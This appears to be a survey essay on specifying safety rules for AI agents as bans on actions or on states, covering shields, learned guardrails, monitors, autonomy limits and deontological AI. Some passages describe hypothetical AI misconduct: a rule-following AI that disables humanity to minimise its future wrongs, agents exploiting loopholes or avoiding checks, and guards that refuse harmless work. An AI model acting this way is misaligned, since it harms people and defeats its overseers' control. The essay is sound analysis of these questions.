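*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposes a kind of rule that restricts changes instead of states. In one scenario, someone tells a program to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. The rule dont-disturb(C) forbids the agent from making condition C false.

Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ describe it after the agent's j-th action. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way of filling in the variables in C, C is true in Wⱼ whenever it was true in W₀.

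Suppose C is the condition that all of Gore's files are protected from readers, but one of them is readable when the agent starts work. A state constraint requiring C would be violated from the start. Dont-disturb compares later states with the starting state, so the agent can leave that file as it is but must not expose any others.

For the disk, Weld and Etzioni use the constraint dont-disturb(f is on tape, or f exists), where f is any file. An agent that obeys it will not delete a file that has no copy on tape. It can still delete a temporary file it created, because that file neither existed nor was on tape at the start, so there was nothing to preserve.

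Their agent plans by adding one action at a time. Before it adds an action, it compares each effect E with each constraint C, using a function violation(E, C) that returns the circumstances in which E would make C false. If the effect is "not P" and the constraint protects "P or Q", the function returns "not Q". If violation is possible at all, the planner has four repairs:

- Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the planner can add the action as it is.
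- Confront: if the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can arrange for that condition to be false when the agent acts.
- Evade: the planner can arrange for the circumstances that violation returned to be absent after the action.
- Refuse: the planner can leave the action out and look for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the agent considers deleting paper.tex to free space. The function returns "paper.tex is not on tape". Disavowing doesn't work, because the file existed at the start. Confronting doesn't work either, because the delete command removes the file unconditionally. The agent can therefore either evade the problem by copying the file to tape first, or refuse.

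If no tape copy exists, a plain guard such as "deleting needs a copy on tape" would only block the deletion, whereas evasion makes creating the copy a task. The test is also fast, with a running time that grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

These constraints override the user's orders. For less serious matters, Weld and Etzioni define restore(C), which requires only that C be true again when the agent has finished. For example, an agent can decompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards. If restore(C) conflicts with the user's goal, the goal takes priority.

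Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, meaning that an agent can satisfy them all at once. No general procedure can decide this for ordinary constraints on behaviour, but dont-disturb constraints only require the agent to preserve what was already true, and an agent that does nothing preserves everything. Even dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P), where ¬P means "not P", are compatible. Together they require the agent to leave P unchanged. Weld and Etzioni interpret their example, the single constraint dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P), or "P and not P", in the same way. Under their literal definition, though, that constraint has no effect, because a contradiction is never true at the start.

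This result depends on Weld and Etzioni's assumption that the world changes only when the agent acts. Their agent can always refuse to act, so it never reaches a state where every option breaks a rule, and it doesn't need repeated removal. This assumption fails for the cart. At the wall with speed 3, d ≥ 0 is true, but braking, keeping speed and accelerating would all make it false, so even the single constraint dont-disturb(d ≥ 0) is impossible to satisfy.

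### Wrong models and hidden states

Derived guards are only as reliable as the transition model behind them. Suppose the cart's brakes fail on one step in ten, but the designer's model assumes that they always work. Her guards then classify d = 3 at speed 3 as safe. From there, the cart has to brake successfully three times in a row, which has a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%, so it hits the wall about 27% of the time.

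Adding brake failure to the list of possible outcomes overcorrects. If the brakes can fail on any step, they might fail on every step, so repeated removal eventually discards every state in which the cart is moving. The only safe state-action pair left at each distance is standing still and staying there.

A designer can avoid both extremes by setting a maximum probability of violation. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) develops such shields for environments whose transition probabilities are unknown in advance. The method uses sample data to compute a range for each relevant probability, wide enough to contain the true value with a chosen level of confidence. The shield uses the worst values within these ranges. It tracks a budget for the remaining risk of violation and allows a choice only if the average budget needed afterwards,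 under those worst values, is no larger than the current one.

With a risk budget of 5% and a known brake failure rate of 10%, the cart can brake at d = 6 and speed 3, because its risk of a crash is about 3.7% if it goes on braking. It can't keep its speed, because that would take it to d = 3, where the risk is 27%. The guard for perfect brakes would allow this move. If the data show only that the failure rate is between 5% and 15%, the shield has to use 15%. At that rate even braking carries a risk of about 8%, so the cart should never have got so close. More data would narrow the range and let the cart move more freely.

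Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for a model with such ranges, their shield allows all safe policies and no unsafe ones. In their experiments, agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew, while shields built on single best estimates of the probabilities could violate the safety limit. The guarantee holds only with the chosen confidence, and the method needs data collected beforehand, from a simulator or from earlier runs without such a shield.

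The agent must also know which state it is in. If the cart's distance sensor can be off by one unit either way, a guard of d ≥ 6 has to become "the sensor reads at least 7". Weld and Etzioni's planner needs complete and correct information about the starting state, and they list relaxing this requirement among their most important open problems. *SafeCommit* relaxes it by testing an action in every situation consistent with the evidence, which leads to more refusals.

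Some actions also change none of the facts recorded in the state. Sending a file leaves all three facts in the file agent's state as they were, so no constraint on those eight states can forbid sending a confidential file without forbidding the confidential file itself. Forbidding only the sending would require adding a fact such as "somebody outside has a copy", but the agent can't observe who has copies once a message has left the company.

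### Guardrails that learn from consequences

An agent built on a language model might read a web page or a written description of a road, so nobody can list all the states it could meet. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues replace the exact calculation with a learned estimate. The designer supplies a margin that measures how far a state is from failure, such as the user's budget minus the total in the shopping basket. The value of a state is the smallest margin the agent will reach from there if it does its best to avoid failure. States with a value of zero or more correspond to K\*.

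Pandya and colleagues used trial and error in simulators to train a small language model, with one billion parameters, to estimate these values. The result, ReGuard, checks each proposed action and substitutes a recovery action if it predicts failure.

One of their shopping tasks shows why looking ahead matters. A basket holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. An unguarded agent removed items costing $68.50, $23.95, $14.47, $34.00 and $209.99, in that order, and was left with a bill of $118.98. Each removal lowered the total, so a check for improvement at each step would have approved all five. But the third removal had already made success impossible, because the agent could remove only two of the four remaining items, and the cheapest two cost $50.99 together.

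With ReGuard, the agent met the budget for seven of eight starting baskets, compared with four or five for small unguarded models. GPT-4o also met it for seven without special training. The test used only eight baskets, so these results are weak evidence.

In the more informative driving test, the agent steers a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of where they are. When ReGuard steered, the car reached its goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A guardrail with direct access to the simulator's true state succeeded in 85%. GPT-5, now an old model, succeeded in 40% with its minimal-thinking setting.

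Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, and paired it with a recovery policy that had succeeded in 82% of runs when it steered throughout. The combination barely improved on the unguarded agents. The monitor gave a warning only when a crash was one step away, and by then the recovery policy often had no safe action left.

ReGuard lacks the guarantee of an exact shield. It still failed in almost a fifth of the driving runs, and it tended to overestimate its ability to recover, approving many actions that led to failure. Training also needs a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, which many tasks for language-model agents lack. ReGuard also learns the consequences for only one fixed specification. If the user changes what counts as failure, the cart's designer can rerun a calculation, but Pandya and colleagues leave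 adapting a trained guardrail to the new rule for future work.

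## Forbidding acts or forbidding outcomes

A derived guard forbids an action only because the action might lead to a bad outcome. Perhaps every sensible ban on an action works this way. If so, "don't accelerate towards the wall" is shorthand for "don't hit the wall", and a designer who had listed every bad outcome would need guards only to save computing time.

People who work on deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, have long argued about whether norms should apply to acts or outcomes. They distinguish what an agent ought to do from what ought to be the case. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded the modern subject, first applied words like "obligatory" and "forbidden" to acts. Goranko's *How deontic logic ought to be* describes how von Wright gradually moved to a logic of propositions, a shift from what he called *Tun-sollen* (ought to do) to *Sein-sollen* (ought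 to be).

Everyday rulebooks forbid both acts and states. Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions*, give examples from universities. "No smoking" forbids an act, and so does the rule that teachers must not disclose a student's file. "No food in laboratories" and "no more than four persons in a lift" forbid states, however they came about. Criminal law can also forbid a state, such as possessing a drug, although people often describe it as concerned only with acts.

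### Meyer's reduction

One way to turn duties into claims about outcomes is to add a proposition, V, that is true when somebody has violated the rules. A state of affairs φ is then prohibited if φ necessarily implies V. *To Do Something Else* notes that this logic applies to propositions and doesn't really analyse actions.

In 1988, the computer scientist John-Jules Meyer applied the idea to actions. He used dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs, in which [α]φ means that every way of carrying out action α leads to a state where φ is true. With Fα for "α is forbidden", his definition is:

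Fα ↔ [α]V

An action is forbidden exactly when doing it always leads to a violation. It is permitted if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden.

Forbidding outcomes works well for preventing an agent from deleting a file that has no backup. Let V be true whenever no copy remains of a file the company needs. Every way of deleting the only copy makes V true, so the deletion is forbidden even though the designer never mentioned deletion.

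The definition fails when a forbidden route leads to an acceptable state. Kulicki and colleagues describe a building contract that specifies the finished product, while safety standards regulate how people work on the site. Workers must use designated passages and must not throw objects. If a worker cuts across the site and arrives unhurt, he is where the passage would have taken him. Nothing is wrong with this state, so the shortcut was not forbidden under Meyer's definition.

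Replacing "every" with "at least one" doesn't solve the problem. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* reports that both versions lead to implausible theorems, and the building contract shows how. In the model Kulicki and colleagues use, the deadline passes with the work finished, with the work unfinished, or with an accident. An unsafe action can lead to any of these. A safe action can't cause an accident but can still leave the work unfinished. Suppose accidents and unfinished work both count as violations. If an action is forbidden only when every execution leads to a violation, workers are allowed to throw bricks, because the work might get finished anyway. If one such execution is enough, throwing bricks is forbidden, but so is working carefully, because careful work might miss the deadline.

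Someone defending the reduction can enlarge the state to record whether anybody has thrown an object, and make V true whenever somebody has. This works formally, and it is the same method that turned rules on histories into rules on single steps. But the designer had to decide that throwing was forbidden before she could mark the new state as bad, so the outcome no longer explains the ban. A ban on an act is shorthand for a ban on its results only if those results are bad for some reason other than the act itself.

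### Marking states and steps separately

In a series of papers that includes *The Deontic Component of Action Language nC+* (2006), Marek Sergot and Robert Craven avoid the reduction by letting the designer judge states and transitions separately. A transition consists of a starting state, an action and a resulting state. Every state and every transition is either green (acceptable) or red. In the building contract, the state with the work finished can be green while the throw that led to it is red.

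One rule connects the colours of states and transitions. Any transition from a green state to a red state must be red.

Bans on states produce bans on steps, as they did for the cart, but the designer can also ban steps that do not lead to any bad state.

However, it doesn't guarantee that the agent has a permitted action. The cart at the wall with speed 4 could be in a green state from which every transition is red. In the logic of Kulicki and colleagues, every action in such a state is both obligatory and forbidden. "Obligatory" means true of all green transitions, which holds trivially when there are none. Repeated removal avoids this by taking such states out of the acceptable set.

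The agent also chooses only its action and can't control which transition follows. If the brakes might fail, braking could result in either a green transition or a red one. To define a guard for braking, the designer still has to decide how much risk of a red transition is too much.

Sergot and Craven required every system to satisfy the connecting rule. Kulicki and colleagues make it optional, though they think it is generally desirable. The optional version can be used to check rulebooks. If one team decides which states are acceptable and another writes the operating manual, a breach of the rule shows that the manual permits a step into a state the first team has forbidden.

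### Refusing to act

Some bans on acts therefore do work that bans on outcomes can't do without extra facts in the state. A separate question is whether a designer should prefer bans on acts when either would do. One reason to prefer them is that an agent can always refuse:

1. Every rule has the form "never do X", where X is something the agent itself does.
2. In every state the agent can refuse to act, and refusing is not one of the forbidden acts.
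3. An agent that refuses therefore breaks none of the rules.
4. A duty to keep the world in a certain state offers no such assurance, because the world may leave that state whatever the agent does, and two such duties may conflict.

If this is right, a designer who writes only prohibitions knows in advance that her agent will never have to break one, however many she writes.

Step 3 follows from the usual definition. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) counts a prohibition as fulfilled whenever the agent does not perform the forbidden action, and an obligation as fulfilled only if the agent performs the required one. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of each for an agent planning an earthquake response. The agent must not have a shelter built within three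 units of time after detecting shocks, and it must stop the water supply within two units of detecting poison in the water. If it detects both and does nothing, it obeys the rule about shelters but breaks the rule about water.

Conflicts between rules matter less if the agent may break a rule by accepting a penalty. Shams and colleagues set the penalty at 5 units for building too early and 10 for failing to stop the water, while running a hospital earns 25. Their agent adds up the rewards and penalties for each plan and picks the plan with the best total, even if it breaks a rule. The argument from refusal matters for rules that an agent may never break.

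Anthropic uses action-based specification for the hard constraints in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. These constraints restrict what Claude itself does and are not goals for it to promote. For example, Claude must never help with a biological weapons attack, but the constraint doesn't require it to prevent one. The constitution notes that Claude can therefore always satisfy all the hard constraints at once by refusing, though refusing is not automatically safe in other respects.

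Step 2 is the weak point. It is plausible for a chatbot, which can nearly always decline to answer, but false for a cart moving at speed 3 and for Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots, whose traffic law sometimes forbids them to stop. Weld and Etzioni needed a similar assumption to show that their dont-disturb constraints never conflict.

### What a monitor can stop

The enforcement argument for forbidding acts rather than outcomes is that a monitor can enforce a ban on the agent's acts but can't, in general, enforce a ban on a state. To enforce a rule, a monitor has to prevent each violation before it happens. It stands between the agent and the world, so it can block the agent's next action, but it can't stop a colleague's actions, a power cut or the passage of time, and these can bring about a bad state without any action by the agent.

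Schneider's monitors stop a program just before a forbidden step, which assumes that they can block every step they see. Basin, Jugé and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013) by distinguishing actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that the file agent must not send anything within an hour of reading a confidential file, because it can block the message. But it can't enforce a rule that the agent must delete every temporary copy within an hour, because it can't prevent time from passing, and blocking the agent's other actions won't get the copies deleted.

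This conclusion applies to monitors that only block. A post-posed shield can also substitute an action, so it could delete the copy. A shield can keep the cart away from the wall, but at run time it does this by checking the cart's own actions. Enforcement therefore has to act on what the agent does, but it doesn't follow that the designer has to start from a list of forbidden acts.

### Recording actions when the state is unknown

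Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that rules against catastrophic risks can't depend on the state of the world:

1. To apply a safety rule, somebody has to be able to tell whether its condition is met.
2. In open-ended environments the state is hard to define or observe, and nobody knows exactly which features of the world would warn of an irreversible catastrophe.
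3. Designers choose which actions an agent has, and the agent can observe its own actions directly.
4. Rules against such catastrophes should therefore refer to actions and not to states.

Osogami is worried about long sequences of actions that are harmless individually but together lead to an unsafe state. He doesn't propose banning each dangerous action, because he thinks designers can simply leave those out. Instead, he proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take up to T actions before it has to consult a person. Regulators could raise the limit as evidence accumulates, and could count only actions with real effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software, rather than every word it generates while reasoning.

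Under one version of the scheme, a developer would submit a list of the agent's possible actions, a proposed limit on the length of action sequences, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. If several agents work together, the limit would apply to all their connected actions. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

In the terms used for the file agent, this is an action-based specification with almost no guards. Each action is either available or not, whatever the state, and the only other control is a counter. This specification would work badly for everyday harms. Deleting a file, for example, is often unsafe in ordinary states, so an agent that could delete files would fail the test with a single action. Osogami is concerned with catastrophes such as human extinction, for which it is more plausible that no single action is dangerous in normal circumstances.

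The evidence Osogami asks for is also hard to get. An agent with only ten actions has 10¹⁹ possible sequences of length 19, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them before allowing a twentieth step. He compares his proposal to limits on the computing power used to train a model, where experience with smaller models supports a slightly higher limit. In both cases, somebody has to assume that risk doesn't jump at the next step. He claims only that longer sequences make more outcomes possible, including dangerous ones, not that length measures risk directly. Even if the limit has no precise justification, it would give people regular opportunities to notice that something was going wrong.

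The claim that actions are easy to record is true mainly of an agent's own logged commands. Criado and Such point out that authorities can't observe black-market sales but can detect the money laundering that follows. They also describe three robots that must not enter an occupied office. Two of them break the rule by moving into an office where the third still is, but they use corridors without cameras, so the monitor detects neither move. A camera then records one of the two leaving that office. The monitor can infer from this robot's earlier state, its location outside the office, that it must have entered while the office was occupied.

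### Harm by doing nothing and harm in small steps

An agent bound only by prohibitions could let people drink the poisoned water after the earthquake without breaking a rule. The designer can add a duty to shut off the supply, as Shams and colleagues do. But then the agent can no longer satisfy every rule by refusing to act, and a monitor that can only block actions can't enforce the duty. The designer therefore loses some of the advantages of prohibitions in the situations where inaction causes the harm.

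Stopping halfway can also be worse than finishing or never starting. Suppose the file agent is moving a folder to another drive and has deleted the old copy but not yet written the new one. If it refuses to continue, it breaks no prohibition, but the folder is lost. Osogami suggests that an agent could shut itself down when it reaches its limit, which could leave a task half-finished in the same way. A designer who relies on refusal therefore has to make sure the agent can stop safely at every point, for example by having it write the new copy before deleting the old one.

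Prohibitions on single acts can also miss harm that builds up gradually. A rule on the agent's history can catch a pattern the designer has foreseen, such as reading a salary list and then sending a message. Deployed systems already use such rules. Kulicki and colleagues mention that marking whole runs as green or red would be more precise than marking single transitions, but they don't pursue the idea. A limit like Osogami's works even if the designer hasn't foreseen the pattern, but it stops useful sequences along with harmful ones.

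### Would an AI that follows moral rules be safe?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about moral rules. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong for reasons other than the overall value of their consequences. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI built on standard versions of these theories could be very dangerous, even though many of them include strong duties not to harm and so look like a promising basis for safe AI.

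His main case uses two common principles. One is that the reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a benefit of similar size. The other is that causing a harm is worse than allowing it. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill combined these in 2021 in what they call the paralysis argument. Almost anything a person does, even driving to the shops, slightly changes when other people conceive children and therefore which children exist. She is then partly a cause of everything those children and their descendants suffer and do. She also causes many benefits, but probably not enough to outweigh the harms by the required margin. If she does nothing, people will still suffer, but she will merely have allowed it. So she ought to do as little as possible.

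D'Alessandro thinks there is a good reply to this argument, but an AI that held the standard principles might still accept the argument, or the related view that having children is wrong. It might then shut itself down. But an AI that wanted to minimise its own future wrongs might expect people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, for example by settling other planets. It could disable or kill humanity first, because this would be a smaller wrong than those it expected to commit later. An AI that refused to commit even the smaller wrong could still try to persuade people to stop having children, and it might be very persuasive.

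These are real dangers for an AI that reasons this way, but they are weaker evidence against bans on acts. In the scenario where the AI attacks humanity, it has turned "do not do wrong" into "make the total of my wrongs as small as possible", which is a goal about outcomes. The persuasion scenario likewise requires an AI that wants the world to contain fewer violations. A guard has no such goal and blocks an action now, whatever the agent might do next year. Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude to respect a hard constraint even if doing so means somebody will later retrain it to break one.

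The paralysis argument raises a different difficulty, which is that a ban on harming is partly a ban on outcomes. "Harm" and "kill" are words for acts, but an act is a killing only if somebody dies. If distant consequences count, a ban on harming covers almost every act. Bans on acts are easy to check and enforce only if the designer describes the acts in terms that a monitor can recognise at the time, such as "send this file".

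D'Alessandro also considers adding absolute prohibitions to an AI's other principles, but these are hard to apply to risky acts. If the AI may not do anything that has any chance of causing serious harm, it can't act at all. If it may act whenever the chance is below some threshold, the threshold is arbitrary, and the rule doesn't help it choose between two prohibited acts. For example, an AI forced to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction should choose the thousand deaths, but the rule simply prohibits both.

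In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) defends absolute constraints and offers a way to handle risk. The agent gives each act two scores, one for how badly it is expected to violate duties and one for how much good it is expected to do. It rounds the duty score to the nearest multiple of some number, compares acts by the rounded score, and uses expected good only to break ties. Suppose each death counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. A 1% risk of killing one person scores −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the agent may take that risk for a good enough reason. A painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient scores −0.5 and stays forbidden, however bad the headache. A one-in-a-million risk of killing a billion people scores −1,000, so the agent won't ignore it just because the probability is small.

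This answers D'Alessandro's complaint about ranking prohibited acts, since −1,000 is far better than −8 billion. The arbitrariness remains, because somebody still has to choose how coarsely to round. Barrington says only that the choice depends on context.

His best argument for absolute constraints doesn't depend on the details. Suppose an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people. It is far more likely that the AI has gone wrong than that its designers would really want this, so a ban will almost always improve its behaviour. Barrington makes a related point about shutdown. It is hard to design an agent that is exactly indifferent to whether somebody presses its off switch. With absolute constraints, the agent can prefer to stay on, as long as it has duties not to interfere with the switch and to comply when somebody presses it.

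Barrington illustrates one odd consequence of the rounding with a revolver. Ronnie is aiming a gun with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at Amber. If the first chamber is loaded, firing will kill her, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If a different chamber is loaded, firing will only frighten her and not firing will do no harm. Ronnie has a duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. If he knew the first chamber was loaded, he would have to hold his fire, because no benefit justifies a certain killing. If he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But if he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and the chance of saving many lives favours firing.

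Barrington accepts this result and argues that it isn't irrational for somebody who believes in duties. But it creates a worrying incentive for an AI agent. Ronnie does better by his own standards if he doesn't look in the chamber, because if he looked, he would always decide not to shoot. A file agent built the same way could have a reason not to check whether a colleague has a file open. The designer would need to add a separate duty to check, much as *SafeCommit* looks for a probe before it releases an uncertain action.

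Rounding also brings back the problem of small steps. If an agent takes 100 acts, each with an independent 1% chance of killing somebody, each risk rounds to zero, but the chance of at least one death is about 63%. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. The shield with a risk budget similarly tracks how much risk remains.

To train such an agent, Barrington suggests either punishing it for taking forbidden risks, even when they turn out well, or adding a second module that vetoes unacceptable proposals. The veto works like a shield, except that the module has to learn which acts to block. Either way, the agent will look for loopholes. If the rule forbids killing, for example, an agent could make people so miserable that they kill themselves. Barrington's defence therefore applies only to "sufficiently well-articulated" prohibitions, which someone still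 has to write.

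## Why general safety rules are hard to write

A general rule has to cover situations its author has never seen. There are usually too many to list, and an author who writes in general terms instead will miss exceptions and side effects. There may also be no reliable way to test whether her terms apply to a given situation. Even without these problems, computing a good set of rules can take too long. Attaching rules to actions helps with only some of these difficulties.

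### Too many cases to list

Suppose the file agent grows into an office assistant with 50 actions, and its designer describes each situation by 30 yes/no properties. That gives 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) states and about 54 billion state-action pairs. Judging one pair per second without a break would take her about 1,700 years. Many combinations will never occur, but she can't skip them unless she knows which ones they are.

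Thirty true-or-false properties give about a billion possible states, too many to list, so a designer has to write rules about properties. The rule "a file may be deleted only if it has a backup and is not in use" mentions only two of the 30 properties. It therefore permits deletion in a quarter of all states, about 268 million, of which the designer may have considered a dozen.

Some of the others will be wrong. Suppose a third property records whether the file has changed since its last backup. If it has, deleting it destroys the changes. The guard does not check this property, so deletion is unsafe in half of the states where the guard allows it, about 134 million. Now suppose a fourth property records whether a program can recreate the file, as with the small preview images that accompany photographs. Nobody needs a backup of these, but the guard forbids deleting them without one. As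 a result, the agent refuses to do something harmless in another 134 million states.

She can fix both mistakes by requiring that nobody is using the file and that it either has an up-to-date backup or is easy to recreate. The new guard still leaves 26 properties unchecked.

These counts exaggerate the practical problem, because some states are far more common than others. If backups run every few minutes, hardly any files will have changed since the last backup. But designers are also unlikely to come across rare states while testing.

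Guards do make the task more manageable. If the safety of each action depends on only three properties, she has eight cases to judge for each action and 400 altogether, instead of 54 billion. But she has to know which three matter, and she can be sure only if she has considered the other 27.

### Exceptions nobody thought of

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, met this difficulty when he tried to give computers common sense. He wanted a program to store its knowledge as sentences in logic and deduce what to do. To plan a river crossing, for example, it would need a sentence stating when a rowboat will get somebody across. The boat must have oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However long the list becomes, somebody can always think of another condition. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem in *Circumscription*.

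Ordinary logic has no good way to add exceptions later. In the section *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, McCarthy points out that if a conclusion follows from some facts, it still follows when we add more. Suppose the file agent deduces from "has a backup" and "not in use" that deleting a file is safe, then learns that a court has ordered the company to keep the file. The earlier deduction remains valid, so the new fact can at most produce a contradiction.

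McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal way of jumping to conclusions. The program assumes that the only things with a given property are those that the known facts require to have it. For example, it assumes that there are no reasons not to delete a file beyond those it knows about, and drops this assumption when it learns of the court order. McCarthy calls such conclusions conjectures, and notes that a program could act on them at once or, more cautiously, first look for facts that might change its plan.

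Assuming that there are no unknown obstacles is safer when a program plans a river crossing by rowboat than when it deletes files. If the program overlooks a broken rowlock, the crossing fails and it can usually try something else. But if it overlooks a court order to keep a file, it deletes the file and can't get it back. An agent that assumes there are no unknown reasons against deletion in effect allows deletion by default.

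Forbidding actions by default doesn't solve the problem either, because the guard on deletion already permits deleting the file covered by the court order. The default helps when a designer forgets an entire action, but not when they include the action and forget an exception.

An action-based specification at least gives the designer an obvious place to add an exception once she has found it, but it doesn't help her find it.

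### Side effects nobody thought of

A designer can avoid listing the conditions for each action by writing a state constraint and calculating the guards from it, but she then needs a transition model that includes everything each action does. Indirect effects are as hard to list as exceptions, a difficulty researchers call the ramification problem. For example, deleting a file might break a spreadsheet that reads from it, which might leave a mistake in next month's accounts.

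The natural solution is to write down only the direct effects of each action, plus general facts from which a program can work out the rest, such as "a spreadsheet works only if its source files exist". But a fact about which states are possible doesn't determine what causes what.

McCain and Turner's *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* illustrates this with a lamp that is on exactly when two switches are in the same position. The first switch is down, the second is up, and the lamp is off. When somebody flips the first switch up, the lamp should come on. But the rule linking the lamp to the switches also allows the lamp to stay off and the second switch to move down by itself. Each outcome involves one change besides the first switch, so a program told to assume as little change as possible can't determine which one will happen.

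In other cases the same constraint could either add an effect to an action or add a condition for taking it. *State Constraints Revisited* (Lin and Reiter, 1994) separates these two roles, as Ginsberg and Smith had done in 1988. McCain and Turner give a simplified version of Lin and Reiter's example. An emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is yellow, and somebody wants to paint the first one yellow. If the decree adds an effect, painting the first block yellow will change the colour of the second. If it adds a condition, nobody can paint the first block yellow while the second is yellow. The second reading is clearly the intended one, but the sentence "the blocks are not both yellow" fits both.

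McCain and Turner propose replacing such constraints with rules that have a direction, such as "if the switches are in the same position, this causes the lamp to be on". An action is then impossible if it would imply a change that it doesn't cause. For example, the constraint that everybody who is walking is alive becomes the causal rule "not being alive causes not walking". This rule gives killing somebody who is walking the added effect of stopping him walking. It also gives any action that makes somebody walk the precondition that he is alive, because walking would imply that he was alive but doesn't cause life.

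Anyone who derives guards from a mixture of facts and safety requirements needs to distinguish the two. Suppose a designer writes "no confidential file is in the public folder", and the agent considers moving a salary list there. If the program treats her sentence as a source of effects, it could infer that the move makes the salary list no longer confidential, and approve it. Logicians use the term "state constraint" for something that is true in every possible state, whereas a safety constraint describes what ought to be true. Nothing in the world changes automatically to keep a safety constraint satisfied, so it should only add preconditions. Facts about how the drive works can add either preconditions or effects, and the designer has to decide which for each fact.

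Once a designer has listed some effects of actions, software can derive others. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2003) describes a system that does this using general rules the designer writes. If she specifies how spreadsheets depend on their source files, she needn't list the broken spreadsheet as an effect of every action that removes a file. The system can't derive effects from a dependency that nobody has specified. Writing the guards directly doesn't solve this problem, because the designer still has to foresee that removing a file could break a spreadsheet.

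### Words without a reliable test

Even a rule with no missing exceptions is useless to an agent that can't tell when the rule applies. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that a law against leaving rubbish in public places assumes that agents can recognise rubbish and public places. Their traffic laws depend on whether a robot can detect its neighbours.

An agent can easily check whether a file is confidential if somebody has labelled every file. Otherwise, it has to judge from the contents. Suppose a drive holds 100,000 files, 2,000 of them confidential, and the agent's test misclassifies 1% of each kind. The agent will treat 20 confidential files as harmless and refuse to send 980 ordinary ones, so about a third of its refusals will be mistakes. The company could make the test stricter to catch some of the 20, but then it would block more ordinary files.

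"Harm" is even harder to specify, because it depends on what happens to people after the agent has acted, and people disagree about what counts as harm. If two sensible managers disagree about whether a blunt performance review harms the employee, no test can match both judgments.

A designer can replace a vague word with something easy to check, such as "any file in the personnel folder". This makes the rule precise, but it would probably cover harmless files, such as an office holiday calendar kept in that folder, and miss sensitive ones, such as a salary list saved elsewhere. The short guard on deletion makes both kinds of mistake for the same reason.

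If nobody can tell whether a file is confidential, grouping the rules by action does not make them easier to apply. A guard on sending files requires that judgement just as much as a table with a row for confidential files does.

### Actions that are too broad or too narrow

Action-based specification also has a vocabulary problem, because the designer has to decide what counts as one action. Suppose she replaces the assistant's 50 actions with a single one, "run this command", which can pass any text to the computer's operating system. The assistant becomes more capable and its specification shrinks to one guard. But that action can list the contents of a folder, delete the folder or send it to a stranger, so no condition on the state alone separates the safe uses from the unsafe ones.

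She could count every different command as a separate action, but there are more than 10¹⁹⁷ possible commands of 100 characters, so she would again have too many cases to list. The practical alternative is a guard that inspects the arguments, the details the agent supplies with the action. For a command, these include which program it runs, on which files, and where it sends the results.

Inspecting the text of the command may still not be enough. The effect of a harmless-looking command such as "Run the clean-up script" depends on what the script contains at that moment, and an agent that can also edit files could rewrite the script first. The guard would have to examine the script as well, but computer scientists have proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will ever delete a file. The designer can permit only commands whose effects she has worked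 out in advance, but the guard will then refuse many useful ones.

Very narrow actions cause the opposite problem. Suppose an agent operates a computer by clicking points on the screen. "Click 640 pixels from the left and 212 from the top" is completely specific, but its safety depends on which button is there. The guard for that click would have to describe every screen on which the button at that point does something harmful.

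Guards are short only if somebody has divided the agent's behaviour into suitable actions. "Delete file f" and "send file f to address x" are suitable because a few facts about f and x determine whether each is safe. The designer can get such actions by giving the assistant separate tools instead of a command line, but the assistant then can't do anything she hasn't provided a tool for.

### Calculating good rules

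Suppose the designer somehow has a complete list of states, actions and effects, and a perfect test for every word. She could then use a computer to find the rules.

Shoham and Tennenholtz studied this problem for groups of agents that share one social law, a set of prohibitions with at most one for each action. They first choose "focal" states, such as the places a robot might need to visit. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent that starts in one has a legal plan that will reach the second, whatever the other agents do within the law. Safety matters in this definition only indirectly, because a collision can stop a robot from reaching its destination.

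A useful law has to strike a balance, because forbidding more lets agents rely on each other more but leaves each of them fewer actions to choose from.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but no known method of finding one avoids enormous running times in the worst cases, and most computer scientists doubt that any method could.

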